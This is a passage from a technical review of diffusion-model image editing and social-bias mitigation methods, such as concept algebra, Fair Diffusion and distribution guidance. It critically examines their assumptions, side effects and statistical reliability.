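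Step 4 uses a perpendicular projection, but the sum does not guarantee that the directions for z and w are perpendicular. Substituting the sum into step 4 leaves an extra term, R · (s_W[new] − s_W[original]). This term disappears if the two sets of directions are perpendicular, or if the new prompt gives the other concepts the same distribution as the original prompt. Wang and colleagues' style edit comes close to meeting the second condition because it changes "a portrait of a mathematician" to "a portrait of a mathematician, in Fauvism style", which keeps the same subject. Their gender edit takes its new component from "a person", which differs from the original prompt in profession and setting as well, so some of those differences could carry over into the edit.

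Wang and colleagues use sex and species as an example of concepts that are not separable. Male deer have antlers and men do not, so no part of an image shows sex in the same way for both. They computed a sex direction from "a buck on the grass" and "a doe on the grass", then used it to edit "a portrait of a nurse" towards "a man", but the nurse's gender did not change. This is only one example, but it is what the theory predicts. Gender and age may have a milder form of this problem, since a beard can distinguish a man of fifty from a woman of fifty but not a boy of five from a girl of five.

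### Unusual pairs of content and style

Wang and colleagues tested concept algebra on combinations of style and subject that rarely occur in training data. They paired seven styles, including Baroque painting, pop art and Gothic stained glass, with seven subjects, including a nuclear power plant, a jazz concert and a contemporary office. For each of the 49 pairs, they compared concept algebra with direct prompting and with Liu and colleagues' method of adding scores. Ten raters saw the results in random order, beside one reference image for the style and another for the content, and ranked them by how well they matched both.

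| Raters' choice | Share | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Concept algebra | 0.476 | 0.023 |
| Adding scores | 0.164 | 0.017 |
| Direct prompting | 0.162 | 0.017 |
| All bad | 0.198 | 0.018 |

Raters preferred concept algebra almost three times as often as either alternative, though they rejected all three images in a fifth of cases. The standard errors are too small because they match those for 490 independent judgements, when ten people judged each of 49 pairs. But even if all ten had always agreed, leaving only 49 independent judgements, concept algebra would still lead by about three standard errors.

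The projection may not have caused the whole lead. For the first 20 per cent of the steps, Wang and colleagues used only the original prompt, which names the subject without the style. Layout forms early in sampling, so delaying the style should by itself help preserve the content. They do not describe a similar delay for the other two methods or test concept algebra without it.

The study also provides little evidence about side effects in pictures of people, for which it has only examples. With the prompt "a portrait of a king", a negative prompt of "male" left the king looking male, while concept algebra with the prompt "female" changed the gender.

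### Giving "mathematician" the gender distribution of "person"

"A portrait of a mathematician" produced almost only men. To change this, Wang and colleagues built the gender direction from "a man" and "a woman" and took the component along it from "a person":

ε_edit = (I − R) · ε("a portrait of a mathematician") + R · ε("a person")

The new samples included both men and women. The paper shows the images but gives no counts, so we don't know the proportions.

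One might expect the edit to produce faces halfway between male and female, since "a person" covers both. It doesn't, because the score of a mixture is a weighted average whose weights depend on the image:

s_Z(x_t) = π_f(x_t) · s_f(x_t) + π_m(x_t) · s_m(x_t)

Here s_f and s_m are the scores for women and men, and π_f and π_m are the probabilities that the noisy image x_t came from a picture of a woman or a man. Suppose x_t is three times as likely to come from a given picture of a woman as from one of a man. If women make up half the pictures for the prompt "a person", π_f is 75 per cent. If they make up 5 per cent for "mathematician", π_f is only about 14 per cent. With the edit, a slight resemblance to a woman therefore strengthens over the following steps, whereas the original prompt pulls the image back towards a man.

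Fixed weights have a different effect. Wang and colleagues also edited "a portrait of a nurse" with the average of the predictions for "a male nurse" and "a female nurse", weighting each by one half whatever the image looked like. The samples were androgynous.

The mathematician edit can only copy the model's distribution for "a person", which may itself be skewed. In *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023) replaced "person" in captions with "woman" or "man" and generated all three versions from the same starting noise. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, 2.0 and 2.1, the "person" images were consistently closer to the "man" images than to the "woman" images. For one set of captions in version 1.4, the average cosine similarity of the final latents was 0.798 with "man" and 0.770 with "woman". The gap is small, and the score measures similarity between whole images, not the number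 of men and women, but it suggests that "a person" is a poor standard of balance.

### Whether "a man" and "a woman" differ only in gender

Concept algebra assumes that the prompts "a man" and "a woman" give the same distribution to everything except gender. Wang and colleagues say that meeting this assumption through prompt design is often not too hard in practice. But if the model also draws women as younger, with longer hair or in different clothes, the estimated gender direction includes those differences.

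In the two-number example, suppose the first number affects only the face and the second only the hair. If the prompts had differed only in gender, u would have been (1, 0), and the edit would have changed the first number from 2 to 5 and left the hair at 1. With u = (0.6, 0.8), the result was (2.6, 1.8). The face received only a fifth of the intended change, and the hair changed more than the face did. The hair number also rose, although the new prompt would have lowered it to 0. Projecting onto a mixed direction can thus cause a side effect that neither prompt would produce on its own.

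There is good evidence that the assumption fails for clothing. In *Auditing Gender Presentation Differences in Text-to-Image Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) added 16 contexts, such as "sitting at a table", to the words "A man" and "A woman". They generated 160 images with each of three models and asked people to mark which of 15 kinds of clothing and accessories appeared. Dresses and skirts appeared more often with "woman", and suits, shirts and slacks more often with "man". Jeans appeared more often with "man" in Stable Diffusion but with "woman" in DALL-E 2, so a direction obtained from the same pair of prompts can have different side effects in different models.

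Wu and colleagues also found differences in the surroundings. They ran an object detector on images from five sets of prompts, and the detected objects differed significantly between the "man" and "woman" versions in every set and model. With this many images, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant, so the frequencies are more informative. After adjusting for the number of prompts, 3 per cent of ponytails in one set from Stable Diffusion 2.0 appeared with masculine prompts, as did 31 per cent of children in another set. Neither study measured age.

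### Checking the direction before using it

The most direct check is to generate images from the prompts that define the direction, using the same seeds, and compare how often other attributes appear. In a simple version, *Analysing Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models using Object Detection* (2023) runs an object detector on images generated from 50 templates, such as "Things owned by a man" and "Things owned by a woman". An object detector won't measure age or hair length, so those need a classifier or human raters.

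The theory also suggests a check on the noise predictions. Under causal separability, a concept with two values has only one direction at a given x_t, whatever the other concepts are. The differences between "a man" and "a woman", "a male nurse" and "a female nurse", and "a male doctor" and "a female doctor" should then be parallel, though not necessarily equally long. If they point in clearly different directions, the prompts bring in other concepts, the concepts are not causally separable, or the network's predictions are inaccurate. Parallel differences are weaker evidence that gender has been isolated, because a model that gives women long hair in every profession would tilt all the directions the same way.

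If a check finds a difference in hair, specifying the hair in both prompts may remove it, for example "a man with short hair" and "a woman with short hair". The evidence is mixed. Wu and colleagues found that, in most of their sets, objects named in the prompt appeared at similar rates for both genders. However, when Zhang and colleagues asked for specific clothing, Stable Diffusion had difficulty generating women in ties, and all three of their models failed to generate men in dresses. Naming an attribute probably works best when the model doesn't strongly associate it with one gender.

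### When adding scores combines concepts correctly

Concept algebra depends on separating concepts. In *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models*, Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues (2025) studied the reverse problem of when concepts can be combined by adding scores. They first define a correct combination, which they call a projective composition. Suppose one model draws a particular dog and another draws oil paintings. A combined distribution is a projective composition if its dogs look like the first model's and its style looks like the second's. Formally, each distribution q_i has a function f_i that extracts the relevant feature, and f_i must have the same distribution in the combined images as it has under q_i.

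The usual way to combine two distributions is

q̂(x) ∝ q_b(x) · [q_1(x) / q_b(x)] · [q_2(x) / q_b(x)]

where q_b is a background distribution. The score of q̂ is the background score plus the two score differences, as in Liu and colleagues' AND with weights of 1. Bradley and colleagues prove that this gives a projective composition, and that an ordinary diffusion sampler produces it, if one can divide the pixels into separate groups M_1, M_2 and M_b such that:

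- under q_i, the pixels in M_i are independent of all the others;
- under the background q_b, all the groups are independent of one another;
- outside M_i, q_i has the same distribution as q_b.

The last requirement resembles the premise about "a man" and "a woman" because it lets each prompt change only its own part of the image.

Whether the combination works can depend on the choice of background. In one of the paper's examples, each "image" is a list of n numbers, and condition i sets number i to 1 and the rest to 0. Combining all n conditions is meant to give a list of ones. The most likely value of each number is 1 when the background is a list of zeros, but only 1/n when the background is the average of all the conditions. Results were similar for computer-rendered scenes, where each model drew one object at a fixed position. Combining the models could put several objects in one picture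 when the background was an empty scene, but often produced no objects when the background was the unconditional distribution.

Most text-to-image edits use the empty prompt, which corresponds to an unconditional background. Bradley and colleagues explain that this often works anyway because, if ordinary images already contain many nearly independent objects, requiring one more changes little else. By the same reasoning, the empty prompt should work less well for a portrait, where the model may strongly link gender, hair and clothing.

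Concepts such as "oil painting" affect every pixel, so they cannot have their own group of pixels. Bradley and colleagues extend the result to features. If some invertible transformation of the image satisfies the three conditions, q̂ is still a correct combination, even if nobody knows the transformation. But this result covers only the density of clean images, and a diffusion sampler may fail to draw from that density. They can guarantee sampling only when the transformation is orthogonal (a rotation or reflection), because Gaussian noise keeps the same form under it. In a test with coloured squares, red and blue combined correctly, but red and yellow gave only a yellow square because yellow also uses the red channel.

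This makes it harder to meet Wang and colleagues' requirement, which applies at every noise level. Causal separability allows any invertible, differentiable way of splitting a clean image into parts, but adding noise can destroy the split unless the parts are perpendicular. Concepts that are separate in finished images may therefore still interfere with each other early in sampling, when the noise is strongest.

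The three conditions also imply that the score differences for different concepts are perpendicular. One can test this, but perpendicular differences do not prove that the combination is correct, since the background must also split into independent parts. *Learning to Be Different* (2026), which studies combinations of diffusion models for choosing actions, notes that a combination can also succeed without perpendicular differences.

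Bradley (2025), in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, looked for this kind of separation in SDXL. Her prompt asked for three animals in a fixed order from left to right (dog, horse, cat), and she measured how much each word affected the score at different positions. Each word's influence was nearly the same everywhere, and SDXL rarely put all three animals in the right places. This suggests that the concepts in a prompt do not each affect a separate group of pixels, even when the prompt gives them separate positions.

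She then compared 24 prompts for animals, art styles, foods and accessories. For each prompt, she averaged the difference from the empty prompt over ten seeds at the first sampling step. Inside the network, the cosine similarity between prompts was 0.41 to 0.47 within a category and 0.27 to 0.33 between categories. If the categories were completely separate, the similarity between them would be zero. Some of the remaining similarity may come from subtracting the same empty-prompt result from each prompt's result, which can make unrelated differences look alike.

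The ratio of within-category to between-category similarity was 1.4 to 1.6 inside the network but 1.31 in the latent, where concept algebra is applied. By this measure, the bottleneck and nearby layers separate concepts better than the noise prediction does. Bradley calls the SDXL results preliminary, and her prompts did not include gender, age or hair length, which may be harder to separate because they all describe the same person.

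## Using the edits to control social bias

Concept algebra takes the proportions of men and women from another prompt, whereas most methods for reducing social bias let the user choose them. Proportions can only be measured across many images, so researchers usually judge these methods by counting how often each group appears in a large sample. The counts can match the intended proportions even when the edits have changed much more than group membership.

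### Choosing the target

In *Fair Diffusion*, Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023) aim for equal numbers of women and men in each occupation. Their method also accepts other targets, such as 70:30 or a country's actual occupation statistics. They describe cases, such as advertising, where someone might want to over-represent a group temporarily, and they decline to recommend any particular proportion. *FairGen* (2025) also accepts any target distribution and lets the use case determine which one is fair. In *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, Shen, Du and colleagues (2023) retrain the model rather than edit its sampling. They balance gender and race while setting age to 75 per cent young and 25 per cent old.

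Each kind of target has a drawback. Real-world shares differ between countries and preserve whatever inequality produced them. Equal shares depend on the list of groups. Each group should make up 25 per cent of the images if the classifier's categories are White, Black, Asian and Indian, but 50 per cent if there are only two categories. *Balancing Act* (Parihar, Bhat and colleagues, 2024) uses both versions and counts brown people as Black in the two-category version, so a set of images could meet that target without showing any South Asian people.

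Binary gender labels cause a similar problem. FairFace, the classifier that Friedrich and colleagues use, labels every face "male" or "female", so a set of images can score perfectly without showing any non-binary people. A third category wouldn't fully solve this, since gender identity can't be read from a face and someone would still have to choose the third group's share. Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and write of "female-appearing" and "male-appearing" people. They also tried non-binary edit prompts, but the results were unreliable.

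### Fairness Discrepancy and its sampling error

Once there is a target, Fairness Discrepancy (FD) measures the distance from it. Parihar and colleagues define it as

FD = ‖p̄ − E[y]‖₂

where y lists the probabilities that a classifier assigns to the groups for one image, E[y] is the average of these lists over all generated images, and p̄ is the target, here equal shares. With two groups, of which one has the share p, this becomes

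FD = √((p − ½)² + (½ − p)²) = √2 · |p − ½|

A 70:30 split between two groups gives an FD of √2 · 0.2 = 0.283. The largest possible FD is 0.707 for two groups and 0.866 for four, so FD values for gender and for four racial groups are not directly comparable.

The FD formula averages probabilities instead of counting people. If a classifier gave every face a 50 per cent chance of being male, the FD would be zero even though no image clearly showed a man or a woman. The androgynous nurses that Wang and colleagues produced by averaging two predictions might therefore score very well.

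FD also has a sampling error that papers rarely mention. If a balanced generator makes N independent images and each counts fully towards one group, the standard error of p is 0.5/√N. FD is √2 times the distance from one half, so its standard error is about 0.707/√N:

| Images counted | Standard error of the share | Standard error on the FD scale |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 0.071 |
| 250 | 3.2 points | 0.045 |
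| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 0.022 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 0.007 |
| 125,000 | 0.14 points | 0.002 |

An FD of 0.002 corresponds to a split of 50.14 to 49.86. This is less than one standard error for samples of fewer than about 125,000 images. With 10,000 images, even a perfectly balanced generator would have an average FD of about 0.006, because chance deviations in either direction raise it. A reported value of 0.001 therefore doesn't show that a method is better than one with 0.006. The error can be somewhat smaller when the classifier's probabilities are not close to 0 or 1, or when a method deliberately balances the images within each batch.

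### Fair Diffusion: a random direction for each image

Fair Diffusion uses Semantic Guidance, the method of adding thresholded noise differences to the prediction. For each new image it works as follows:

1. Look for a biased concept, such as "firefighter", in a table that the user has set up.
2. Choose a direction at random. With probability ½, the edit goes towards "female person" and away from "male person". Otherwise it goes the other way.
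3. Generate the image with the original prompt and both edit prompts.

To get 70:30 instead of equal shares, the user changes the probability in step 2.

Friedrich and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with about 150 occupations, using the prompt "A photo of the face of a [occupation]". They generated 250 images per occupation, then generated them again from the same seeds with the edit. For comparison, they searched the training data, LAION-5B, and found 1.83 million images that matched the occupations.

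The unedited model was more biased than the training images for 56 per cent of occupations, about equally biased for 22 per cent and less biased for 22 per cent. These figures don't prove that the model itself amplifies bias. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which much of the apparent amplification came from comparing images made with short, neutral prompts with training images that had detailed captions.

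With the edit, the median share of women was between 46 and 54 per cent, both for occupations with mostly women in the training data and for those with mostly men. Friedrich and colleagues treat this range as fair. Some occupations remained outside it, which they attribute partly to the non-binary nature of gender. Sampling error is a simpler explanation for many of these cases. Even if every edit succeeded and the classifier made no mistakes, choosing the edit's direction at random for each of an occupation's 250 images would put nearly a fifth of the occupations outside the range. Using each direction for exactly half of the images would remove this variation. Other failures had clearer causes. For example, the prompt for a dishwasher often matched pictures of the machine.

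The random choice also ignores what the unedited image would have shown. Suppose a model draws 70 men and 30 women. Half of the men receive an edit towards "female", and half of the women receive an edit towards "male". If all edits succeed, 35 men and 15 women change, although changing 20 men would have been enough to balance the set. The method would also change the gender in half of the images from a model that was already balanced. Each unnecessary change of gender could also alter age, hair or clothing.

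Fair Diffusion's edits also had side effects. When Friedrich and colleagues edited "A photo of a woman" towards terms such as "Asian", "African" and "European", the edits changed hair colour and style, lip colour, and the shape of the nose, cheeks and chin. Some of these changes could reasonably be part of how the model represents ethnicity, but changes to hairstyle or lipstick are harder to justify. The prompts "homosexual" and "gay" usually produced male couples, so an edit meant to vary sexual orientation also introduced a gender imbalance.

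### Switching the attribute partway through sampling

Choi, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Sampling in Diffusion Models through Switching Mechanism*, instead aim to make the images generated for two groups so similar that no classifier can tell which group an image belongs to. They measure this with the balanced error rate, the average of a classifier's error rates on the two groups, which is 50 per cent when the classifier does no better than guessing.

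Their method starts sampling with one attribute, such as "man", and switches to the other, "woman", at step τ. This is the kind of prompt switch that Sammani and colleagues used to measure when a concept can still enter an image. Choi and colleagues choose τ so that the steps before and after the switch have equal influence. They calculate

D(t) = g(t)² · (∇ log p_t(x_t | s_0) − ∇ log p_t(x_t | s_1))

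where s_0 and s_1 are the two attributes and g(t)² is again the noise rate. They then look for the τ at which the total of D before the switch equals the total after it.

This might work because two runs from the same starting noise, one going from "man" to "woman" and the other from "woman" to "man", would end at the same image if D were the same along both paths and the two totals matched. In practice, D depends on the noisy image, so it differs between the runs as their paths separate. The totals are also long vectors, so one value of τ generally can't make them equal in every element. The algorithm uses one batch of images to pick the value that leaves the smallest difference. After that, sampling takes no more computation than usual.

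Choi and colleagues tested the method on a model of Black and White faces, for which the calculation gave τ = 640 on a scale from 1,000 down to 0. They trained classifiers to recognise race from generated images and tested them on real photographs. The balanced error rate was 8.5 per cent after training on ordinary images, 54.8 per cent after training on switched images, and 41.8 per cent after training on images made by mixing the two attributes' embeddings. A classifier trained on photographs and tested on switched images had a balanced error rate of 50.7 per cent.

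The last result also shows that this goal can be met without equal shares. The classifier made errors on 62.6 per cent of the images with one race label and 38.9 per cent of those with the other, so it assigned about 63 per cent of the first set and 61 per cent of the second to the same race. The two sets looked alike, as intended, but neither was evenly mixed.

Switching a sensitive attribute such as gender can be useful for creating training data. In a test on celebrity portraits, Choi and colleagues trained classifiers on generated images. Switching gender lowered the accuracy for gender from 93.0 to 55.7 per cent but left the accuracy for smiles almost unchanged, at 88.1 per cent compared with 88.4. They conclude that switching changes the sensitive attribute without much effect on others, but smiling was the only other attribute in this test.

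The pictures suggest that the method can mix traits of the two groups. In Stable Diffusion, it produced a woman with a moustache and a man in a pink dress, because traits formed before the switch between attribute prompts remained afterwards. Choi and colleagues present such combinations as an advantage, since ordinary sampling rarely produces them, but a moustache would be a side effect for someone who just wants more female doctors. The two prompts specify the group for each stage of sampling, but not which of its traits will remain in the final image.

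### Balancing a whole batch

Parihar and colleagues avoid assigning a gender to each image in advance. Their distribution guidance looks at a batch of unfinished images, estimates the shares of the groups and pushes the whole batch towards the target. At each step it works as follows:

1. Run the first half of the U-Net on every noisy image in the batch to get the bottleneck features h_t.
2. Use a linear classifier to estimate the probability of each group from h_t.
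3. Average these probabilities over the batch.
4. Compute the chi-square distance L between the averages and the target shares.
5. Replace each image's features by h_t − γ∇L, where the gradient is with respect to that image's features and γ sets the strength.
6. Run the second half of the U-Net on the changed features and take an ordinary sampling step.

The classifier takes little compute to train because the bottleneck features already contain much of the information that separates the groups. Parihar and colleagues used 2,000 celebrity portraits, which CLIP labeled for gender and race. They used DDIM inversion to get each portrait's features at every step and trained a separate linear layer for each step. Training took about eight minutes on one graphics card.

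The formula for the gradient shows what the edit does. For two groups, let y_i be the estimated probability that image i shows a man, a the average of these probabilities over the N images, and w_t the difference between the classifier's weights for "male" and "female" at step t. Then

∇L for image i = (dL/da) · (1/N) · y_i(1 − y_i) · w_t

All the images in the batch move along the same direction, w_t, but by different amounts. The factor y_i(1 − y_i) is 0.25 for a completely ambiguous face and about 0.01 for one classified with 99 per cent confidence, so the ambiguous face moves about 25 times as far.

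Parihar and colleagues see this as the main advantage. In a preliminary experiment, they divided images of women into four groups by how confidently a classifier recognised them as women, then tried to turn all of them into men. The images the classifier was least confident about changed easily, while those it was most confident about became distorted. A method that assigns genders at random will sometimes edit the difficult images, whereas distribution guidance mostly leaves them alone and changes the easy ones.

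They compared several methods on a face model trained on the same collection of portraits, with 10,000 images per method and attribute. The table gives FD for each attribute and, for gender, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). Single-image guidance assigns each image to a group and uses a classifier's gradient to push the image toward that group.

| Method | FD, gender | FID, gender | FD, race | FD, glasses |
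|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.178 | 54.6 | 0.334 | 0.251 |
| Single-image guidance, classifier on predicted clean images | 0.127 | 48.9 | 0.326 | 0.051 |
| Single-image guidance, classifier on bottleneck features | 0.113 | 51.5 | 0.184 | 0.118 |
| Bottleneck editing after Kwon and colleagues | 0.001 | 37.4 | 0.214 | 0.330 |
| Distribution guidance | 0.049 | 50.3 | 0.113 | 0.014 |

Distribution guidance reduced the gender imbalance from about 63:37 to about 53:47. Bottleneck editing achieved the best FD and FID for gender, yet Parihar and colleagues found visible flaws in its images, some of which had collapsed into unnatural faces. They show only a small selection of images, so we don't know how common the flaws were, but their presence is a good reason not to judge a method by these two scores alone.

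Uneven targets were harder to reach. When Parihar and colleagues asked for 20 per cent women, the FD from that target fell from 0.478 to 0.168, which corresponds to about 32 per cent women if the method stopped short of the target. When they asked for 10 per cent White people, the FD was 0.325, which corresponds to about 33 per cent. They say that the images closely follow the target, which seems too generous. The figures are also inconsistent between tables. An FD of 0.178 from equal shares implies about 63 per cent women in the unedited images, but an FD of 0.478 from the uneven target implies about 54 per cent, so comparisons within a table are safer than comparisons between tables.

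Batch size matters mainly when batches are very small. FD was 0.108 with batches of two images, 0.062 with ten and 0.046 with a hundred. From 25 to 200 images, it ranged from 0.046 to 0.059, a difference that could be mostly chance. But the method makes little sense for a single image. With equal shares as the target, the loss for a batch of one is lowest when the classifier gives each gender a probability of 50 per cent, so guidance would push the face towards an ambiguous gender.

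A classifier trained on celebrity portraits didn't work for Stable Diffusion 1.5 because the generated images looked too different from the portraits, so Parihar and colleagues trained a new one on 10,000 images made with the prompts "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female". They then compared their method's gender FD with that of two other methods. One of these, ITI-Gen, learns an addition to the prompt for each group from sets of reference images.

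| Method | No occupation named | Doctor | Firefighter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.317 | 0.355 | 0.235 |
| ITI-Gen | 0.049 | 0.072 | 0.184 |
| Fair Diffusion | 0.227 | 0.035 | 0.036 |
| Single-image guidance | 0.026 | 0.021 | 0.097 |
| Distribution guidance | 0.024 | 0.015 | 0.093 |

Fair Diffusion did best for firefighters, and distribution guidance did best in the other two columns. However, the differences between distribution guidance and single-image guidance are tiny. Even with 10,000 images per value, 0.024 and 0.026 would be indistinguishable. Other attributes remained further from balance. Among doctors, the FD fell from 0.356 to 0.191 for race and from 0.488 to 0.194 for age.

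Because w_t is the same for every image at a given step, one could measure its average side effects over many faces, as with Haas and colleagues' directions. Side effects are likely. If the men in the training images are older or have shorter hair than the women, the classifier can use age and hair to recognise them, and the guidance will change those traits too.

### A weak push on the starting noise

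Distribution guidance works because some unfinished images need only a small change to end up in the other group. One could apply the same idea earlier by moving the starting noise slightly towards noise that tends to produce images of a minority group. The original prompt would then control the rest of sampling. Sammani and colleagues discarded unsuitable seeds, whereas this gentler method would adjust them.

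Weak guidance of this kind should mostly affect images near the boundary between groups. Stronger guidance could change more images, but early changes also affect layout, and Park and colleagues found that edits at the very start were unstable in Stable Diffusion. Even weak guidance can change traits other than gender. For example, guidance from the prompt "female doctor" can favour starting noise that leads to young women in a particular pose. A fair test would compare the finished images with those from the original seeds and count poses and ages as well as genders.

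### Bias changes with the sampler

An unedited model's level of bias can change with its sampling settings, so no single level can serve as the baseline for every method. Roos and colleagues kept trained networks fixed and varied only these settings. They measured the share of "bias-aligned" images, which match the dominant association in the data, such as lawyers being male.

When Stable Diffusion 2.1 was given the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and sampled with deterministic DDIM, the share of men rose from 94.9 to 98.7 per cent as the number of steps increased from 6 to 250. Women fell from about one lawyer in 20 to one in 77. Each share is based on 673 to 7,127 images, so the change is much larger than sampling error. Image quality, measured by HPSv2, soon stopped improving, but the bias kept growing.

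Stronger guidance had a similar effect. Roos and colleagues trained a model on faces in which most young people were women and most old people were men. The generated images could be less biased than the training data at low guidance scales, but were more biased at high scales. Ho and Salimans warned about this kind of harm to underrepresented groups, though the training data here was artificially biased.

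But the effect of guidance depends on what the groups look like. In another experiment, each digit from 0 to 9 had a usual background colour. Strong guidance reinforced the bright colours associated with 0 to 5 but weakened the associations for 6 to 9, including the grey background for 9. Roos and colleagues think that guidance pushed colours away from the overall average, which was grey, so it can weaken a group's association with its typical appearance when that appearance is close to the average.

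Roos and colleagues had expected fresh noise during sampling to produce more of the rare cases, but in the experiments with coloured digits, more fresh noise usually increased bias. Noise at the very beginning or end made almost no difference, which suggests that it matters while the background colour is forming. They propose that most sampling paths lead to common combinations, so a random jump is more likely to move onto such a path than off it, and that taking few steps causes numerical errors that happen to lead to rarer images. Neither explanation has been tested directly. The number of steps mattered only with fresh noise in the small models but mattered without any in Stable Diffusion, so one mechanism may not explain both.

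A comparison of debiasing methods should therefore use the same sampler, number of steps, amount of fresh noise and guidance scale for every method and for the unedited baseline. Otherwise a method could look fairer only because it used fewer steps. Each method's effect is its difference from the baseline at the same settings. Repeating the comparison at several settings would be even better, since a method could lead at 20 steps but not at 100.

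The lawyer figures were published in 2026 but cover only one prompt in an older model. *DebFilter*, also from 2026, works with Stable Diffusion too. Neither estimates bias in the newest image generators, which may differ in their training data and in how they process prompts. Measuring their bias would require new samples, and 1,000 images per prompt would be enough to estimate a nearly even gender split to within about three percentage points.

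### What a user specifies

The methods differ in how clearly they name a target, but none of them identifies the whole change in advance:

| Method | What the user specifies | What this leaves unidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Fair Diffusion | A prompt for each group and the probability of choosing it | Other concepts in the prompts' noise differences |
| Attribute switching | Two prompts or labels; the algorithm finds the switching step | Which traits remain from before the switch |
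| Weak push on the starting noise | A prompt or classifier and a small strength | Poses, ages and layouts that accompany the favoured noise |
| Distribution guidance | Labelled images for a classifier and a target share | Other concepts that help the classifier separate the groups |
| Sampler settings | Numbers such as the guidance scale or step count | The concept itself, since no setting names one |

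A target share is the least informative of these specifications because it sets how many images should fall into each group, but not how an edit should change each image. Two edits could both produce 50 per cent women while one changed only faces and the other also changed clothes, poses and backgrounds.

More recent methods intervene at other points in the process. *DebFilter* (2026) adjusts the values in the cross-attention layers and can target one object among several in an image. *Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) adds a term to the guidance formula, as Safe Latent Diffusion does. With both methods, someone still has to compare the finished images to find out what else changed.

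### Equal shares with unequal pictures

Even a perfect balance of two attributes can hide a strong link between them. Suppose 100 generated doctors have the following genders and ages:

| | Young | Old | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Men | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| **Total** | **50** | **50** | **100** |

The FD is zero for gender and for age separately, even though nine out of ten women are young and nine out of ten men are old. Measuring the FD over the four combinations of gender and age captures this imbalance. Their shares are 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45, each 0.2 away from the target of 0.25, so the FD is 0.4.

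Parihar and colleagues tried to balance combinations of attributes directly. For gender and race together, they report that distribution guidance reduced FD from 0.684 to 0.224. When they added glasses, making eight groups, it fell only from 0.768 to 0.408. The direction of these results is plausible, but their size is doubtful. In a related test with target shares of 0.40, 0.10, 0.40 and 0.10, they report an FD of 1.444 for the unedited model, although the formula can't give more than about 1.07 for that target. The calculation may have used a different formula or contained an error.

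Balancing combinations also requires someone to list them beforehand, and pose is easy to overlook. Using Shi and colleagues' "side pose" feature to change the gender balance could also turn people towards the camera, and that change would not show up in gender or age counts.

Signs of a person's occupation can change as well. Friedrich and colleagues say that Fair Diffusion keeps occupation-related features, and their example pictures support this. But they measured the results with a face classifier, which would count a female firefighter the same with or without a helmet. Choi and colleagues report that attribute switching tends to remove elements that strongly influence the context. If that happened more often in pictures of women, there could be equal numbers of men and women while the men looked more like members of the profession.

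Friedrich and colleagues already have much of the material for a better check. They made over 37,000 images with Fair Diffusion, each from the same seed as an unedited image. The dataset behind FairFace has labels for age and race as well as gender. Comparing all three between the images in each pair would show how often a change of gender came with a change of age or race, and whether this happened more often when the edit added women than when it added men.

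## Locating a change from differences between noise predictions

Comparing ages and races across pairs of images shows what an edit changed, but only after sampling has ended. Noise predictions can be compared during sampling. They have the same grid layout as the noisy image, so subtracting one from another gives a map of where two prompts have different effects. The map is good for locating a change but much less useful for identifying which concept changed.

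### The difference map in DiffEdit

Couairon, Verbeek and colleagues (2022), in *DiffEdit*, use this map to decide which part of a photograph to edit. To turn a horse into a zebra, the method finds the region as follows:

1. Add Gaussian noise to the photograph at 50 per cent strength.
2. Predict the noise with the prompt "zebra", and again with "horse" or the empty prompt.
3. Remove extreme values and measure the size of the difference at each position.
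4. Average the result over ten random draws of noise.
5. Rescale the map to run from 0 to 1 and keep the positions above 0.5.

The predictions differ on the animal's body, where the two prompts call for different colours and textures, and hardly at all in the background. DiffEdit then denoises the photograph with the prompt "zebra" and restores the original noisy image outside the mask at every step. The masks usually extend a little past the region that needs editing, which helps the new content blend in. *InstructEdit* (2023) reports better masks than DiffEdit's for editing one part of an object or only some of the objects in a group, so the plain difference map is probably less precise for details such as hair.

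The last step makes the map unsuitable for judging how large an edit is. Rescaling sets the largest value to 1, so the mask always contains something, even if the two prompts have almost the same effect. The differences are usually small before rescaling. For their theoretical analysis, Couairon and colleagues estimate the average difference between prompted and unprompted predictions at 0.02, on a scale where the predictions have a size of at most 1. Checking the size of an edit therefore requires the original values.

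The map also does not show which concept changed. It records only the size of the difference at each position, so a narrower jaw and a younger face could produce the same bright patch. Keeping the full vector would not identify the concept either, because a noise difference points towards everything the model associates with the prompt.

Even so, the map could help explain a side effect. In the imagined pair at the start, an edit labelled "woman" also lengthened the hair, either because the vector encoded long hair or because later sampling steps added it. Suppose someone applies the edit at a single step, and the noise difference at that step is close to zero where the hair will be. If the finished images still differ there, the later steps probably added the hair. A large difference around the hair would be harder to interpret, since it could come from a change in hair colour or in the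 background.

### From squared differences to information

The brightness of a DiffEdit map has no unit. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition*, show that squaring the noise difference and adding it up over all noise levels gives an estimate of information, which one can express in bits. Let ℓ = log(ᾱ_t/(1 − ᾱ_t)) be the log of the signal-to-noise ratio. The information that a prompt c carries about an image x is then

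i(x; c) = ½ ∫ E[ ‖ε(c) − ε(∅)‖² ] dℓ

where E averages over the random noise added to x. The squared length is a sum over positions, so each position j has its own share:

i_j(x; c) = ½ ∫ E[ (ε(c) − ε(∅))_j² ] dℓ

These shares form a map that adds up to the total. To measure what one word w adds when the rest of the prompt, c, is already known, one replaces the empty prompt with c:

i_j(x; w | c) = ½ ∫ E[ (ε(c, w) − ε(c))_j² ] dℓ

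In practice, the network predicts the noise once with the whole caption and once with the word left out, at many noise levels.

The link to information comes from a second formula. For an ideal noise predictor,

log p(x | c) − log p(x) = ½ ∫ E[ ‖ε − ε(∅)‖² − ‖ε − ε(c)‖² ] dℓ

A prompt is informative about an image if it helps the network tell the image from the noise. The error formula and the squared formula have the same average over all pairs of images and prompts, because an ideal predictor's remaining error is uncorrelated with anything computed from its inputs. They can differ for a single pair, because the error formula becomes negative when the prompt makes the image less likely, while the squared formula can't go below zero.

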